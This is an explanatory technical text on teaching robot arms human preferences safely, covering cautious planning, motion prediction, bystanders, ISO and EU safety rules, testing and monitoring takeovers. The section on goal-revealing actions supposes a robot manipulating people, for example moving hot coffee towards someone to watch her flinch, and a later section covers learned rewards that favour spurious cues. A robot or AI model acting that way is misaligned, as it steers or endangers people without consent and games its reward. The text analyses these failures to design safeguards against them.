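A robot can't always ask what a person wants, because the person may be on the phone or the arm may already be halfway across the table. It can plan cautiously instead. A *worst-case planner* chooses the plan whose lowest possible score is highest. The shortcut could score −10 and the detour always scores 0, so the planner takes the detour, even if the chance that the person minds the shortcut is one in a million.

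Such a planner won't ask whether she minds the shortcut, even when it can. In the worst case she does mind, and the robot takes the detour with 0.3 deducted for the question. That scores −0.3, which is worse than taking the detour straight away, so the robot never asks and never learns that the shortcut is fine.

A less extreme method is to average over only the worst part of the belief, such as the worst 20%. This average is known as the *conditional value at risk*. With p at 0.1, the worst 20% for the shortcut consists of the 10% in which she minds and another 10% in which she doesn't:

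(0.10 × −10 + 0.10 × 2) / 0.20 = −4

The detour still scores 0 and asking scores 0.7 on the same measure, so the robot asks if it can and otherwise takes the detour.

| Share of the belief that counts | Shortcut, p = 0.1 | Shortcut, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (the ordinary average) | 0.8 | 1.88 |
| Worst 20% | −4 | 1.4 |
| Worst 5% | −10 | −0.4 |

The last column shows how this caution affects an overconfident robot. If the robot wrongly sets p to 0.01, looking at the worst 20% doesn't stop it from taking the shortcut, but looking at the worst 5% does. If 0.01 was right, though, that caution loses the robot a lot, 1.88 points on every trip. And if the robot's list of possible objections is long enough, every route looks bad under at least one of them, and the arm may not move at all.

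Caution also depends on the zero point of each reward function. The person's behaviour doesn't reveal that zero point, because adding the same amount to every route's score leaves her choices unchanged. Suppose the reward function under which she minds gives 20 extra points to both routes. The shortcut now scores 10 if she minds and 2 if she doesn't, while the detour scores 20 and 0. The worst case is 2 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour, so the same planner takes the shortcut. An engineer can remove this dependence by measuring every score relative to a fixed reference, such as the detour.

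Being cautious about the reward makes most sense when a mistake would cause serious harm and the robot can't ask the person what they want. If the worst outcome is minor, such as coffee arriving slightly late, it is enough to choose the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over what the person might want.

### Predicting where a person will move

Even if the robot knows how much room someone wants, it still has to predict where she will be. A common approach uses the Boltzmann-rational model and assumes that she is moving towards a likely goal. A high β makes the forecast narrow, which lets the arm pass close to her, but this is dangerous if she suddenly reaches for something the robot didn't consider.

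In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had the robot estimate β while watching the person. When the person moves in ways that are unlikely under the robot's model, the robot lowers its estimate of β and its forecast spreads out.

Suppose her hand can move in five directions, and the robot infers that she is reaching for her phone. If the model is working, she moves towards the phone with probability 0.9 and in each of the other four directions with probability 0.025. If it isn't, each direction has probability 0.2. The robot initially assigns a 90% probability to the model working.

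| Unexpected movements so far | Belief that the model is working | Forecast for the phone | Forecast for each other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

If the arm stays out of any area that her hand has more than a 5% chance of entering, it can use the other four directions at first. After one unexpected movement, it has to avoid all four. The robot only needs to detect that its explanation of her movements no longer fits, without working out what she is reaching for.

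The researchers demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a person, and follow-up work in 2019 extended it to several robots and several people. The problem is harder for an arm at a table, because it works within reach of the person and may have less than a second to respond. The forecast widens only after the person first moves unexpectedly, so the arm has to be slow enough, or far enough away, for that movement to be harmless. A wide forecast can also cover so much of a small table that the robot has no room to move.

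### Actions that make people reveal their goals

A robot can also act so that the person's next move reveals more about their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for *critical decision points*, situations where people with different goals would do different things next. They score each situation by summing the differences in predicted actions between every pair of goals.

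Suppose a person and a robot are cooking together, and the robot doesn't know whether she is making salad or stew. If both recipes need an onion next, the robot learns nothing about which dish she is making by watching her fetch one. So the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients itself. She then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the recipe. The robot looks four moves ahead and favours actions that are useful for many recipes and likely to make her next moves informative.

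The researchers simulated 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps. The method added 0.70 unnecessary steps, compared with 7.02 for a method based on information gain and 11.0 for a method that updated its belief without trying to influence the person. The information-gain method often committed to the wrong recipe too early. In a test with a real robot arm, for example, it fetched an onion for a smoothie.

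In a second task, a robot played hide-and-seek. It let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a critical decision point, and then moved out of sight to see which way the hider went next. With real robots, it caught the hider in 27 steps on average. Random searching took 39 more steps, and direct pursuit took 24 more.

These results show that the method can work, but not how well it works with ordinary people. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and one of the researchers played the human in the real-robot tests. Someone who had planned another dish might make stew because the robot had already fetched the ingredients, and the robot would then count her choice as evidence that it had guessed correctly.

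The same reasoning could also lead a robot to manipulate people. Fetching an onion is harmless, but the robot might move hot coffee towards someone to see whether she flinches. In the shortcut example, asking carries a penalty of 0.3 and has a net value of 1.5. If flinching were as informative as an answer and the penalty for the time the test took were only 0.05, the test would have a net value of 1.75. The robot would then choose the test over asking, because the reward doesn't account for her alarm unless an engineer includes it.

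A sensible limit would be to allow only actions the person would accept whatever her goal is. The cooking robot's preference for generally useful actions already pushes it in that direction, but that preference is only one term in its score. The robot could also tell her what it is doing. Saying "I've brought everything both recipes need, so you can choose" would probably reveal her goal just as quickly, without secretly steering her.

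### The bystander nobody asked

So far, the person teaching the robot has also been the person it might disturb. Now suppose the teacher is waiting for coffee at the far end of the table, and a colleague is sitting beside the shortcut. The shortcut saves the teacher time worth 2 points. The colleague loses 12 points if he minds, which has a probability of 0.1, and nothing if he doesn't.

If the robot adds the two people's rewards together, the shortcut is worth 2 or −10 and asking is worth 1.5, as before. But the robot has to ask the colleague, because it may learn nothing about him from the teacher's answers about what she wants. If the robot considers only her reward, it takes the shortcut every time with complete confidence.

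In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended assistance games to several people with different interests. When the robot adds up everyone's rewards, people have a reason to exaggerate. The teacher could claim that fast coffee is worth 20 points to her, which would outweigh her colleague's 12. Fickinger and colleagues studied a game in which people show their preferences by making choices that affect them, so anyone who misleads the robot has to accept a worse option for a while. They explored how far this discourages misleading choices.

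That approach is of little use for people who never teach the robot. A visitor who sits down beside the arm has given no demonstrations or answers, and may not know that he can. The robot could start from what most people want, but an average doesn't show when a few people would object strongly.

Adding up rewards can also produce an unfair result even when the robot knows everyone's preferences. If ten people each gain 2 points from faster coffee, their total of 20 outweighs the colleague's 12, and the robot carries the mug past his elbow. Most people would probably accept that reasoning for a slightly annoying noise but not for the risk of a burn.

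It would be reasonable to let the teacher decide how fast the arm brings the mug of coffee and how close the mug passes to her own laptop, but not how close it passes to anyone else. The arm would keep well away from anyone who hadn't agreed to let it come closer, and anyone at the table could stop it, even if they had never taught it anything.

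## Setting fixed safety limits and testing the trained robot

A robot that follows a weighted reward can sacrifice someone's safety, because a large gain on one feature can make up for a loss on another. Suppose its arm can take a direct route, which scores 0.1 for distance from the person and 1.0 for speed, or a wide route, which scores 0.8 and 0.5. With weights of 0.6 on distance and 0.4 on speed, the wide route scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.46. If the robot misreads a few pushes and ends up with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the direct route scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.56.

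An engineer can prevent this by making distance a constraint as well as a feature:

maximise R(ξ), subject to d(t) ≥ S at every moment t

Here d(t) is the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and S is a fixed minimum. The planner rejects every trajectory that breaks the limit before it compares rewards, so errors in the reward weights cannot make it choose one. Since the planner may be wrong about where the person will be, a separate monitor with its own sensors should enforce the limit while the arm moves. Feedback can then increase the distance the robot keeps, but cannot reduce it below S.

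Someone still has to choose S, and a limit that is too generous can stop the robot from doing its job at all.

### Limits on distance and contact force

The main reference for factories and warehouses is ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the load and the task. Part 2 now contains most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, the same arm is more dangerous when it holds a hot metal bolt than when it holds a box of tissues.

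*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. The robot slows down as someone approaches and stops if the gap becomes too small. The usual calculation adds four distances:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C

The person moves at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time t_r and its stopping time t_s. The robot keeps moving at speed v_r until it reacts, then travels a further distance d_s while braking. C is an allowance for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches in before the sensors detect it. The table assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and an arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. With the same braking, the arm stops from 0.5 m/s in 0.15 seconds.

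| Robot | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Braking | Allowances | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s, reacts in 0.8 s | 1.76 m | 0.80 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 2.91 m |

The last row is a policy that carries out eight actions at a time without checking its surroundings, as some of the policies trained by imitation described earlier do. It would need almost three metres, which is a good reason to have a separate, faster system do the monitoring.

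Even an arm that is barely moving needs 0.36 m of separation under these assumptions, because the person covers 0.16 m while it reacts. Separation monitoring therefore suits a robot that crosses a room better than one that puts a mug down in front of someone. It can't apply while a person guides the arm by hand or pushes it. The standard includes two other kinds of collaboration for those cases, hand-guided control and *power and force limiting*, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy.

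Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. A simple model treats the person's skin and flesh as a spring:

peak force = v × √(k × μ), where μ = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the two moving masses. For a 0.6 kg hand with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, and an arm whose moving parts act like 5 kg, μ is about 0.54 kg and a collision at 0.5 m/s peaks at about 100 newtons. Halving the speed halves the force. If the hand is pinned against the table, it can't recoil, so the full 5 kg counts and the peak rises to about 306 newtons, not counting any force from the motors.

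This is why ISO distinguishes brief contact from contact that traps someone. Its limits for both are in an informative annex, which gives guidance, whereas the annex on separation distance is normative, or part of the requirements. Another informative annex covers how to validate an application that relies on limited force.

### What the limits miss

The coffee robot may fall outside ISO 10218-2. The standard excludes consumer products for household use, service robots to which the public has access, and healthcare. It also excludes loads that could be dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. An engineer can borrow the standard's calculations for a home robot, but can't claim that meeting the standard shows the robot is safe in a home.

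Neither limit covers everything that can go wrong with the load. An arm can point a knife straight at someone from 1.2 m away while still meeting a 1.09 m separation limit. Even when the safety system works perfectly, an emergency stop to protect someone's hand could throw hot coffee over it. Stopping from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds means decelerating at about 3.3 m/s², which tilts the surface of the liquid by about 19 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, the coffee rises about 1.4 cm at the front edge, and more if it sloshes. A lid, a half-full mug or a lower speed would reduce this risk more than a better reward function.

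People can also feel unsafe near a robot that never touches them. In the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, an automatic stop prevented all collisions, but participants still gave some thumbs-down answers about distance. Learned preferences can help by adding clearance, slowing the arm or turning the knife away, all within the fixed limits.

### What European law requires

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. Products placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale. The Regulation does not cover household appliances that fall under the EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, so the maker of a home robot would first have to establish which law applies.

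The central concept for a learning robot is the *safety function*, a protective function whose failure could increase a risk. Annex I of the Regulation has a category for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It includes both separate safety components and systems built into a machine. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, confirms that both need assessment by a third party. When the system is built into a machine, only that system is subject to this assessment.

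On a plain reading, this gives manufacturers a legal reason to separate safety from learning. If a conventional scanner enforces the 1.09 m limit and the learned reward only chooses among routes outside it, the reward performs no safety function. A learned camera model does perform one if the robot relies on it to notice people and stop. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour", so it is less clear how the Regulation applies to such a model if the manufacturer trains it once and never updates it.

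Annex III contains the safety requirements themselves, and several bear directly on teaching:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
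- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command.
- The design should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

Under the first rule, an owner could teach the arm a closer route with a series of pushes, but those pushes must not reduce a minimum distance that protects people. The third rule legally requires what was argued earlier, that a stop command should work regardless of the robot's estimate of what the person wants. The last rule is hard to meet with methods that rely on someone watching constantly and taking over in time. Annex III also requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress of working with a machine, but sets no numerical limit for it.

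#### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally treated AI safety components in machinery as high-risk systems, in addition to the rules for machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

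Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The amending text, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires these additions to apply by 2 August 2028. Until dedicated standards or specifications for machinery exist, authorities will presume that a high-risk AI system meets the AI-related requirements in Annex III if it complies with the relevant AI Act standards. The amendments leave the January 2027 date unchanged.

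Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt regulated products because a second layer of rules would duplicate the first. Critics object, in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, that the change leaves workers without equivalent protection until 2028. They are partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has its own rules for learning machines but leaves out subjects they point to, such as data governance and bias. Those subjects matter if, for example, a person detector was trained on few examples of wheelchair users. But Caroli also reports that AI in other regulated products has until the same date in August 2028, so the wait comes largely from the general postponement rather than from the change for machinery. The larger risk is that the Commission finishes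 its rules late or makes them weaker.

### Testing what the robot has learned

The engineer should first test the fixed limits by measuring the real arm's stopping distance and contact force while it carries its heaviest load. The engineer can then test the learned reward and policy, starting with the tests that put nobody at risk.

#### Held-out comparisons

The easiest test is to hold back some of the person's answers during training and check whether the learned reward predicts them. With only ten answers, the robot can train on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat this until it has predicted each answer once. If the person picks the better clip 90% of the time, even the true reward will match only about 90% of the answers, so a perfect score would be due to luck.

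Small samples give an imprecise estimate of the reward's accuracy. A reward that correctly predicts 18 of 20 answers has a measured accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Active questioning tends to pick pairs that separate the remaining candidate rewards, so an engineer who wants to know how well the reward predicts answers about ordinary pairs should hold back some randomly chosen pairs for testing.

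A reward can also rank almost every pair of routes correctly and still lead the robot to choose a bad one. For example, if a reward ranks 1,000 routes perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong, so it is right on 99.8% of them. A planner that picks the highest-scoring route will still choose the worst one every time. The engineer should therefore also show the person the robot's chosen route next to a few sensible alternatives and ask which is best.

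#### Changed layouts

Some mistakes appear only when the layout changes, so held-out pairs from the same layout can't reveal them. The next step is to move the laptop, the person and the mug independently. Three positions for each give 27 layouts, which are easy to test in simulation and feasible to test on a real arm with an empty mug and a dummy in the chair.

The most useful test layouts separate things that were together during teaching. If the laptop was always beside the person, at least a few tests should put them at opposite ends of the table. For each layout, the engineer can record the robot's smallest distance from the person and from the laptop, the largest tilt, and whether the owner would have chosen a different route. The worst case is more informative than the average across layouts, because a robot that does well on 26 tables may come very close to someone on the last.

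#### Accidental cues

A reward model can learn a cue that only happened to accompany good behaviour in the training data. Suppose that in every training clip, the routes that gave the person more room also took longer. A neural reward model could learn to reward slowness instead of distance, and it would still perfectly predict held-out comparisons from the same clips. A robot trained to maximise that reward might then move slowly while very close to the person.

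In a systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien and colleagues found that learned rewards with very low test error could still produce poor policies. Irrelevant features, noisy answers and missing information about the scene all made the problem worse. Optimising such a reward drove the policy into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

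To look for such cues, an engineer can change one thing at a time and see how the score responds. For the slow-is-good reward, the results might look like this:

| Change to a clip | What the score should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mug passes 10 cm closer to the person, same duration | Fall | Falls by 0.02 |
| Same route, two seconds longer | Stay about the same | Rises by 0.30 |
| Different tablecloth | Stay the same | Stays the same |

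Here two extra seconds count 15 times as much as 10 cm of clearance, which an owner is unlikely to have intended. Duration and clearance are easy to change in simulation, but changing either in a real video usually means recording it again.

This only finds cues that the engineer thinks to test. The engineer can also have the planner search for the trajectory with the highest reward, leaving the simulated arm free to move in strange ways, and then watch the result. This second method is well suited to the failure that Tien and colleagues described, because the planner optimizes the reward as hard as training does.

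Some later methods remove particular cues in advance. Robometer does this for video length, and CRED can do it for features that always occurred together during teaching. Both still need the test, because even a sensible cue, such as progress towards the destination, can mislead, as it apparently did when the lid hit the bowl.

### How many runs are enough

Once the arm works in simulation, the engineer has to decide how many real runs to make before anyone relies on it. If the robot fails on a share p of runs, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%:

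n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Time at one minute each | What that rate means at five coffees a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour | One failure every four days |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours | One every 20 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours | One every 200 days |

As a quick approximation, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/n. If one run fails, the engineer needs 93 runs in total, instead of 59, to support a failure rate under 5%.

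Many of the experiments described earlier that used real robot arms ran about 20 trials per method. That can be enough to show that one method is much better than another, but it is too few to show that a robot is safe. Even if a robot succeeded in all 20 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Fifty-nine runs across one table without a failure are evidence about that table. If the engineer makes six runs on each of ten tables, and the robot tends to succeed on all six or fail on all six, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 60. By the same calculation, a robot with no failures on those ten tables could still fail on as many as 26% of tables.

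A pass-or-fail result also leaves out how close the robot came to a collision. Two robots may both complete 59 runs without a collision, but if one never came within 25 cm of the dummy and the other twice came within 2 cm, the second clearly needs more work. Recording the smallest gap in each run shows this difference well before a collision happens.

Testing alone quickly becomes impractical for rare and serious failures. Ruling out a burn rate of one in 100,000 deliveries would take about 300,000 runs without a burn, or more than half a year of continuous operation at one minute per run. The engineer has to reduce such risks through design, for example with a lid or a lower speed, and use testing to check that those measures work.

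### Trials with people

Tests with a dummy can't show whether people feel comfortable around the robot or understand how to correct it. Published studies offer little guidance on either question. In their October 2026 review, Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records on robots that learn from human feedback, and only 20 met their criteria. Ten of those were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The participants in the larger studies weren't representative of the intended users.

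The studies also measured some things much more often than others:

| What the studies measured | Number of studies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How many pieces of feedback people gave | 8 |
| Satisfaction | 5 |
| Mental workload | 5 |
| Robot behaviour that affects safety, such as collisions | 4 |
| Trust | 1 |
| Perceived safety | 1 |

These counts come from a narrow selection of studies. The review covered publications from 2020 to 2025 in a single database and included only experiments with real participants that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms may have missed relevant work. Still, these studies should be the most likely to measure trust and perceived safety, since all of them had to measure some effect on the person.

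The statistics for clean runs also apply to people. If 12 people sit beside the arm and none of them objects, as many as 22% of similar people might object. With 25 people, the figure is 11%. A small pilot is good for finding common problems, such as a stop button nobody can reach, but it will easily miss the minority who find the robot frightening.

A trial to decide whether the robot is ready for release should let participants teach it their own preferences, rather than telling them what to prefer, as many of the earlier experiments did. It would make sense for them to come back a few days later and say whether the robot still does what they want. People who sit nearby without teaching it should take part too, since they bear much of the risk.

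The trials can start with an empty mug and a slow arm, then move to cold water, and use hot coffee only once the earlier stages have gone well. Participants should rate both how safe they felt and whether the robot did the job. The results should include participants who say nothing.

### Monitoring takeovers after release

Owners will put the robot in situations that nobody tested, however careful the trials were. Takeovers are a warning sign that is easy to record, and each one marks a moment when someone thought the robot needed help. The simplest measure is the number of takeovers per 100 deliveries.

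Suppose the normal rate is two per 100 deliveries, and the manufacturer investigates whenever 100 deliveries produce six or more. If the rate hasn't changed, this gives a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If the rate has tripled to six, it raises the alarm within the first 100 deliveries in just over half of cases. At five coffees a day, 100 deliveries take 20 days. Pooling data from many homes would detect a general problem within hours, but it could hide a problem limited to one home, such as one caused by a new pet or a rearranged kitchen.

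A falling takeover rate is harder to interpret. The robot may have improved, or its owner may have stopped watching, got used to leaning out of the way, or given up on it. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions can save effort, but warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. Takeovers should therefore be compared with measurements the robot can make itself, such as automatic stops, its smallest distance from a person, and how often the owner uses it. If takeovers fall while automatic stops increase, people are probably relying on the safety system instead of watching the robot themselves.

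The reason for a takeover matters as much as the number of takeovers. A person might take over to steer the mug away from a child, put it on a different coaster or show the robot off to a friend, and each would add one to the count. A short optional question afterwards, such as "Was that for safety?", would separate the urgent cases from the rest. Recordings from a home are also private, so the owner should be able to decide what leaves the robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires some learning machines to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. This requirement doesn't give manufacturers permission to collect other data.

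Takeovers can also become training data, but retraining on them changes the weights that passed the tests. Gao and colleagues note that newly trained weights need validation before release. For a large update, this means repeating the held-out comparisons, the tests on changed layouts and the count of clean runs. Repeating 59 runs after every push would be impractical, so small changes made at home need a quicker check. The robot could test each change on a fixed set of simulated tables and go back to its previous weights if any route comes too close to someone.
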